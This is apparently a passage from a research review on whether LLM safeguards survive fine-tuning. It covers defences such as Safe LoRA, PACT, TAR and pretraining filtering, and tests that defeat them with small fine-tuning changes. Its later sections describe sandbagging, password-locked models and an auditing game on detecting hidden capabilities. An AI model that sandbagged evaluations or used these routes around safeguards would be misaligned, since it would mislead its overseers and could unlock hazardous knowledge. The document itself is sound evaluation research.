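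The eight standard questions were a good guide to the overall amount of misalignment, but not to its kind. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one EMERGE behaviour. After training on insecure code, the eight models scored an average of zero on the standard questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Costa and Vicente's average ratings fell sharply after the same kind of training, but they used different models and training settings, and an average can fall even if few answers drop below the cut-off of 30.

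### Measuring a model that has changed

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council examined these measurement problems for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Their paper, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), points out that two well-known papers on LoRA variants meant to preserve safety trained different layers and used different ranks, learning rates, numbers of passes through the data, harmful questions and models to judge the answers. If the two papers report different results for how much safety a method preserves, any of these differences could be the reason.

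Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest starting from what the person fine-tuning the model wants to achieve. They chose four tasks whose answers a program can check, and a dataset of general instructions. They fine-tuned four models on each of the five with LoRA, at rank 16 or 64, on either the query and value matrices or all the main matrices. They saved a version after each of five passes through the data, which gave 400 versions. Each version answered 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections. One judge, Llama Guard, decided whether each answer was harmful, and another decided whether it complied with the request.

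The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful for the original model and the version that was most accurate on each task. A company would probably choose that version.

| Model | Original | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
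| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and some are improvements. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The two alarming figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, are misleading because models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered the unsafe questions the same way, and Llama Guard classified many of these replies as harmful. It therefore counted a partial loss of conversational ability as a loss of safety.

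The same fault can make a model look safer on a different measure. Suppose a model answers "C" to a request for help with fraud. A search for refusal phrases would find none and count the attack as a success. StrongREJECT would give the answer the lowest ratings for specificity and convincingness, so it would score (1 − 0) × (0 + 0) / 2 = 0, the same as a perfect refusal. The answer is useless to a fraudster, but neither result shows whether the model would refuse if it could still write a proper answer. The fall from 27.0% to 5.2% for Qwen3 4B after training on yes-or-no questions may not be a real improvement, because that training also left models giving very short, incoherent replies.

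To detect such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which indicates how unlikely a text seems to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, and pᵢ is the probability that a separate model, GPT-2, assigns to token i. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A high value is a sign that an answer may be incoherent and that a judge's verdict on it may be unreliable. The researchers also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the model's new task, so that a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions gets multiple-choice safety questions.

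Even when a model's answers are coherent, different measures of safety can conflict. As training went from one pass through the general instructions to five, Llama 3.2 1B complied with more unsafe requests but gave fewer harmful answers. This is possible because an answer can comply without containing anything dangerous. The difference between the measures may partly explain why Fraser and colleagues, who counted compliance, found a substantial loss of safety in every case, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who mainly counted harmful answers, often found little. Results can also depend on the questions asked. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on one collection of unsafe questions and less safe on another.

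Safety after fine-tuning also varies by chance. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests after the same training on Dolly, depending on the random seed. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results when text generation involved some randomness, and the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. A single training run and a single test are therefore weak evidence that one method is a few percentage points safer than another.

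### Which tests a company should repeat

A company that adapts a tested model should repeat the safeguard evaluation, even if its data is harmless and its adapter is small. It should test both the original and adapted models with the same questions, judge, system prompt and settings, rather than rely on the developer's published figure, which may come from a different setup. It also needs to test the exact version it will use, because safety can change between one pass through the data and the next, and retraining on the same examples may give a different result.

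Along with the refusal test, the company should check coherence and general ability, and someone should read a sample of the answers. The company should also ask ordinary questions from outside its field, some of them in the format of its training data, because emergent misalignment may appear only in the answers to those questions. If the developer tested for deception or sycophancy, the company should repeat those tests.

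The developer's findings about dangerous knowledge are more likely to remain valid. A few thousand customer-service conversations contain no virology, so they should not teach a model much about dangerous viruses. This is an inference from the content of the data, and it would not apply to a drug company that trained a model on laboratory reports. That company should repeat the biology tests. A company should also repeat them if its model scored low only because of unlearning, since further training might bring the knowledge back.

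The developer's tests of filters outside the weights apply only if the company keeps those filters. Even then, the company should test the whole system again, because the fine-tuned model may produce answers that the developer did not test the filters on.

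## Attempts to make safeguards survive fine-tuning

The possible defences depend on who controls the training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service runs the training itself, so it can limit what the training changes or correct the adapter afterwards. A business that adapts an open-weight model for its own use can do the same, to avoid weakening the model's refusals by accident. If an attacker has downloaded the weights, the only defence is one the original developer built into them before release.

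### Correcting the update

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024) propose a small addition to LoRA that removes the part of an update most likely to weaken safety. As Marchenko Breneur and colleagues explain, the method takes its safety directions from V, the same difference between safety-trained and base weights that Ponkshe and colleagues used. For selected layers, it keeps only the part of the LoRA update BA that lies along the main directions of V. In two dimensions, if the safety direction were the horizontal axis, an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0). Hsu and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned with this method on only harmful data stayed about as safe as the original. They also report that, with a mixture of harmless and harmful data, the method reduced the loss of safety and preserved performance on the customer's task.

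One weakness is that V contains everything that changed between the two versions, including the ability to follow instructions. Removing whatever lies outside V may therefore delete something the customer wanted. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues shrink those parts of the update instead of deleting them, multiplying each by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is roughly the ratio of the part's size (the sum of its squared entries) to the size of the part fully inside the safety subspace. This halves a part of equal size and cuts one nine times as large to a tenth.

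### Protecting the words of a refusal

A company can also intervene during training. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe PACT, a method that protects the model's tendency to use certain words. To find these words, they had a safety-trained model answer harmful questions. At every position in each answer, they compared the probabilities that this model and the base model gave each possible token. They averaged the difference for each token and selected the 50 tokens with the highest averages, which include "I", "cannot" and "provide".

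These tokens strongly affect safety. When Wang and colleagues artificially raised the scores of all 50 in Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they raised the scores of random tokens instead, the share was 35.0%.

During fine-tuning, PACT minimises

loss = task loss + λ × KL(safety tokens)

where the second term is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions, calculated only over the safety tokens and weighted towards the most important ones. The model is free to change its use of other words. A complication is that the original model's predictions become less reliable when it reads a harmful training example, because the harmful text makes a refusal seem less likely. Wang and colleagues therefore blend in the predictions it makes when it sees the answer so far without the request. In one experiment, this step alone reduced harmful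 answers from 18.9% to 6.7%.

PACT and Safe LoRA were tested on 4,500 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that received an answer Llama Guard classified as harmful.

| Model and task | Original | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 1.6 | 71.3 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging film reviews | 1.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 6.4 |
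| Qwen2.5-7B, sorting news | 1.6 | 83.7 | 94.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 0.3 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 8.0 | 63.3 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, school mathematics | 0.0 | 89.5 | 67.4 | 12.1 |

In one of its best results, Safe LoRA kept Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers at 0.3%, but the model's accuracy in mathematics was 72.9%, slightly below the 73.4% it had before any fine-tuning. The projection had apparently removed the useful part of the update along with the harmful part. In the two Qwen tasks where Safe LoRA failed, the model learned the task well but also learned to give harmful answers. Safe LoRA is also the earlier method that worked for Marchenko Breneur and colleagues in Gemma-3-4B, without reducing performance, but not in Llama-3.2-3B. Researchers with a rival method ran both sets of tests, and they had less reason to look for Safe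 LoRA's best settings.

PACT's results are more consistent, and it usually reduced accuracy only slightly. On the Qwen mathematics task, the model scored 80.9% with PACT and 81.7% with ordinary LoRA. But with PACT it still gave harmful answers to 29.5% of requests in another collection, HarmBench, up from 7.0% before fine-tuning. All the harmful training examples came from one public collection, and the experiments did not include a customer who chose data to get around the defence. A company could reasonably use PACT against accidental damage or careless data, but there is less evidence that it would stop a determined customer.

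### Training against simulated attacks

For open-weight models, a developer can try to find weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) do this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by simulating attacks during training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then uses two nested loops.

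In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the current weights and fine-tunes it for 64 steps to recover the removed knowledge. In the outer loop, the developer measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do worse. The developer also trains the model on ordinary text, so that it keeps its other abilities. If θ stands for the weights, the outer loop minimises

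a × average attack success(θ after attack) + b × loss of ordinary ability(θ)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps would be very expensive. TAR uses an approximation, finding the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones.

How well the safeguard held depended heavily on how attack success was defined. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the error was huge for the attacker's first few steps and then fell quickly. Training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over many possible next tokens worked better. After enough outer steps, this held the attacker back for all 64 inner steps.

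They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score 25%.

| WMDP subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | RMU after attacks (average) | Other knowledge, no defence → TAR |
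|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR's average resistance is impressive, but an attacker needs only one method that works. For example, if 22 attacks left the biology score at 29% and four raised it to 70%, the average would still be about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied against PEFT and against some learning rates unlike those used in its training. The variation against PEFT is a serious gap because PEFT takes little compute.

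TAR also did less to protect refusals than to suppress knowledge. After five kinds of fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. The TAR model was also rated lower for conversation, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

### Independent tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR's published biology model and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. They say an earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

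Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise developers' own attack with the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the order of the training examples. At two of the learning rates tested, the most harmful of five runs gave almost the same result as the original model without the defence. They reproduced the published result when they kept the examples in their original order, so it was accurate but depended on an order that favoured the defence. When they reran three of TAR's original 1,000-step attacks, changing the random seed was enough to make that defence fail too.

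Other small changes altered the results considerably, including different training software for the same attack and a slightly different prompt during the test. Qi and colleagues conclude that developers should state exactly which attacks a defence withstands. They compare this to a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The current version of the TAR paper makes a narrower claim of resistance to "hundreds of steps".

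Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result they know of from tests by other teams is around several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a model trains on a batch of examples at each step. With 32 examples per batch, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples. For TAR, however, the claim and the test were both measured in steps, and the defence failed within a fifth of the number first claimed.

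All these tests used fine-tuning, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* shows that defences against it can also fail against changes that need no training.

### Scoring the whole run

Most studies test a model before and after an attack. This misses an important difference between a model that stays safe for 400 steps and one that fails at step 50, if both end up equally harmful. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each step t, they calculate

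score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the whole run. The published values are between 0 and 1, so readers can treat them as averages.

Multiplying safety by capability before averaging prevents a model from getting credit for being safe and capable at different times. Suppose a model has a safety of 1 and a capability of 0 for the first half of the run, then the reverse for the second half. Multiplying its average safety by its average capability would give 0.25, but multiplying at each point and then averaging gives 0.

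Of the 11 models tested, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini ranked first with 0.358, although it had no special defence. The Llama 3 model with TAR came last with 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means that the model answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below chance, probably because it was failing to give valid answers. Hossain and colleagues had also found that TAR's resistance came with a large loss of ability.

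The measure has problems. A model that guessed on every four-option question would score about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, more than the TAR model and about the same as Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 0.194. A model that never knew much biology also scores well on the safety part. Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences in score mean little, such as the difference between Llama 3 8B with another defence, latent adversarial training (0.321), and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B (0.316).

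Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini did well because of its training data, much of which is synthetic. If so, controlling what a model learns may be more effective than suppressing it later.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without text related to biological threats in their training data. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion contained more high-quality and specialised text.

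The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 specialised biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small language model then classifies the rest, and the filter removes those flagged as likely to contain the unwanted knowledge. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre GPUs, and the second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

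The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two blocked terms. This cut 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining, including many harmless ones. They found no loss of ability outside biology with either filter.

O'Brien and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text for up to 10,000 steps. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the result does not depend on an adapter's limited capacity. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than models with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes material on the forbidden topic. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking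 but did not affect the filtered models' biology scores.

This is probably the strongest published evidence for a safeguard built into open weights, but the 10,000-step figure comes from the developers' own tests, as did the earlier claims that later proved too strong. The two lead researchers also helped write Casper and colleagues' favourable review of the approach. The models were small, had no instruction tuning and answered only multiple-choice questions.

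Running 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in itself either. The attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. They cite the cost of making the WMDP datasets and tests, and think a truly dangerous dataset could require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much such data an attacker would need.

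Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. An attacker could achieve the same effect by connecting a model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models protected against supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

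Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers have filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so removing those documents can prevent a model from learning it. A model doesn't need such precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, so filtering can't replace refusal training.

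### The gpt-oss comparison

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with a much larger model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data of gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse. o4-mini is a hosted OpenAI model that performs similarly on general tests but had not had its biology data reduced in the same way. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but the two performed about equally well.

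The simplest explanation for the different results is the amount of data removed. Suppose 40 documents describe a laboratory technique. Removing half leaves 20, which may be enough for a model to learn it, while a strict blocklist might remove nearly all of them. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a fact, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether they require more extensive filtering.

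The studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested knowledge of specialised facts, whereas many of OpenAI's biology tests involve finding mistakes in laboratory procedures or working out why an experiment failed. A model that reasons well might need less specialised knowledge for these tasks, so even a stricter filter might have had less effect on OpenAI's tests than it did on WMDP-Bio.

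The OpenAI comparison is also the weaker experiment. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in the filtering, so they can attribute the difference in biology to the filtering. OpenAI compared two separately developed models, and other differences in their training could have hidden a modest effect. The comparison also doesn't test the filter for hazardous text, because the only difference Wallace and colleagues identify between the models is the reduction in biology data.

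Wallace and colleagues also conclude that an attacker might gain little from giving gpt-oss more biology data, since halving the amount made so little difference. This is plausible for general biology, but it doesn't follow for the specific hazardous material the filter was meant to remove.

A developer's statement that it filtered the pretraining data is weak evidence of safety unless the developer also reports how much data it removed and what the model could do after others tried to teach it the removed material. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't report even how much data they filtered.

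## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capabilities

Evaluators can also use fine-tuning to look for dangerous abilities that a model has but doesn't show when asked, because a small amount of training may bring them out. Researchers have tested how well this works by deliberately hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them.

### The limits of prompting

If an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts, the best score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because another prompt might do better. Nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

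In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of problems. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give such answers, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. If a reasonable prompt would work but the evaluator doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

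A capability may be hidden because the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation, but the cause can also be innocent. For example, some models have given worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

When fine-tuning fails to improve an ordinary model's score, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the method failed to find it. Planting a hidden ability removes this ambiguity because the researchers know how well the model performs when unlocked. They can then calculate

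recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% when unlocked and 50% after fine-tuning, for example, fine-tuning has recovered 75% of the hidden performance.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models by training them on two kinds of examples. Some contained a password and a strong model's answer to a problem, while the others had no password and a much weaker model's answer. The trained model performed well when the prompt contained the password and imitated the weaker model when it didn't. Most of the locked models had 7 billion parameters and imitated a model with 1 billion.

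The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. They tested four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. For the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. A model can't learn to solve thousands of programming problems from one solved example, so it must already have had the ability. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because an answer of one letter contains less information and is easier to memorise.

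Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password. But fine-tuning on demonstrations from a subject outside the lock's training data was not very effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their unlocked performance, however many answers were used. This is a problem for some real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which might not have brought out everything the newer model could do. If a model is better than any person at a task, good demonstrations may not exist.

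An evaluator who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them, and can then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. One method used 640 attempts per round, so if a model solved only one problem in 1,000, about half of the rounds would contain no correct answer.

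### Comparisons with other methods

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some of their models had only a password lock, while others also had circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on a forbidden topic. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both reveal hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

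Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how it changed the activations. Instead of adding a vector, they set the activations to a chosen value along one direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

Here h is the vector of activations, v is a direction of length 1 that separates honest from locked behaviour, and h·v is the position of h along that direction. The formula replaces this position with t, the average position when the model answers honestly. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the position was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. If v were the horizontal axis in two dimensions, activations of (−28, 5) would become (68, 5).

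In that model, accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way from the locked value to the honest one (roughly 31), then rose sharply. Setting the position to 0 moves it only 29% of the way, which helps explain why this simpler edit recovered just 34% of the hidden performance on average.

The researchers tested the method, which they call reference-grafting, on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school science questions, it recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. A figure above 100% means the model did better than it did with the password. The method also worked on two of the original models from *The Elicitation Game*, where it recovered 94% and 99%, but it recovered only 44% on a third.

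The two methods used different information in this comparison. Reference-grafting needs no training or correct answers, but it needs a record of the model's activations while it behaves honestly, which Le and colleagues obtained by supplying the password. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have such a record. Without any use of the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

Honest activations from a different subject, school science, recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge. But the method did not transfer between kinds of sandbagging, since a direction found by telling a model to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model trained to underperform. Reference-grafting is therefore good evidence that editing activations can recover hidden capabilities, but it can't yet replace fine-tuning.

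Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, found fine-tuning much less reliable. They fine-tuned Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game* on a small number of correct answers. They compared this with putting five worked examples in the prompt and with their own method, which switches off selected attention heads (separate units within each layer's attention component) and then trains a few parameters in their place. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs for the methods that involve training.

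| Method | Base model, password | Chat model, password | Base model, password and circuit breaking | Chat model, password and circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the models with only a password, both kinds of fine-tuning did worse than prompting. Results also varied a lot between runs. On the first model, the standard deviation was about 12 percentage points for LoRA and 17 for full fine-tuning. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on three of the four models, but the results vary too much to conclude that it is better.

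These results conflict less than they seem to. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations to unlock MMLU performance, so training on a few single-letter answers may not have been enough. They also made no special effort to build locks that resist clever prompts, and the prompting results suggest that these locks didn't resist them well either. An evaluator should therefore try prompting as well as fine-tuning, and repeat the fine-tuning several times before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

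The results for circuit breaking are harder to reconcile. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models, and no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the hidden performance. In one of the original circuit-broken models, reference-grafting seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the model's choice of letter. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and reference-grafting recovered only 35% of the hidden performance in usable form. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how much ability an evaluator has recovered.

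### An auditing game

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could work this out without being told. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A "red team" prepared five models, and a "blue team" had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests.

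Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter model. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak did so only on cybersecurity exercises that involved using software tools. The other three were benign. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

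In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The probes had correctly flagged Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the warning.

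In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing. A single demonstration of a test question greatly raised Cedar's scores, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The team had identified Oak correctly in the first phase, but became less suspicious of it because training on other tasks didn't improve its results in the cybersecurity exercises. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the exercises themselves. When the researchers did so after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

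Fine-tuning brought out the hidden performance whenever the demonstration came from the test on which the model was sandbagging. Training on a different test worked less reliably. One demonstration from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, raised Cedar's score on the cybersecurity exercises by 17 points, but Oak showed almost no such gains.

Benign models improved too, which made detection difficult. One demonstration raised the benign model Baobab's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points, and the blue team kept wrongly suspecting it. Most of the models, benign or not, won or drew nearly every game of tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, because the opponent always responded the same way and they could copy the moves. Even when a model is sandbagging, its improvement can overstate how much it was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 when given its password.

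Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers fine-tune models on the tests they care about. A developer that only wants to know what a model can do at its best can use the higher of the scores from before and after fine-tuning, without deciding whether the model was underperforming on purpose. The developer still needs detection methods to find out whether its training has produced a model that sandbags.

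The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the capability tests mostly fell too, so a helpful-only model might still be hiding abilities. Earlier studies had recovered hidden performance through fine-tuning, but often with training data much closer to the tests.

The game involved one blue team and five models, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. The blue team did better in an earlier trial with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign models.

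### Tests on unlearned models

Unlearning can also leave an ability in a model but make it harder to reach. To measure this, Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge about hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published TAR model, for a total of 65. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six kinds of tampering. Two of the tampering attacks changed the model's activations, and one deleted selected weights (pruning). The other three were LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

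The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the best version from each unlearning method. Guessing would score 0.25.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt-based attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
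| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking, reduced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26. The best prompt-based attack raised it only to 0.28, so an evaluator who used prompts alone might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, restoring about 91% of the lost accuracy.

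The last column measures how much hazardous knowledge a method suppressed without harming the model's other abilities:

score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

General ability is a weighted average of three other tests. Representation rerouting lowered it by about 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.96, where a perfect method would score 1. The score is based on the model before any attack, so it doesn't reflect that tampering removed nearly all the effect of the method that ranked first.

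Undoing the unlearning took little training. Fine-tuning attacks, each using at most 16 steps and 128 examples, restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every method that had kept the model's general ability. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. But as in other studies, TAR had badly damaged the model, lowering its score on a test of written answers from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1.

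Che and colleagues also looked for patterns in which attacks worked on which models. They measured the gains in accuracy from 11 attacks on each of 65 models, then used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit related weaknesses. If so, evaluators may be able to learn a lot from a few well-chosen attacks. The finding may not apply widely, however, because all the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and most were successive versions from the same eight training runs.

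### Predicting unseen prompts

Users of a hosted model usually can't tamper with its weights, but they can write prompts that its developer never tried. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether tampering results could predict how well unseen prompt-based attacks would work. For each of 65 models, they compared the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers with the best of five prompt-based attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the models.

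As a stricter test, team members linked to the UK AI Security Institute ran a private prompt-based attack that the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually overstates how vulnerable a model is to prompts, which makes it a cautious estimate. The paper's list of contributions includes the opposite claim, that fine-tuning overestimates robustness, but this contradicts the abstract and the results.

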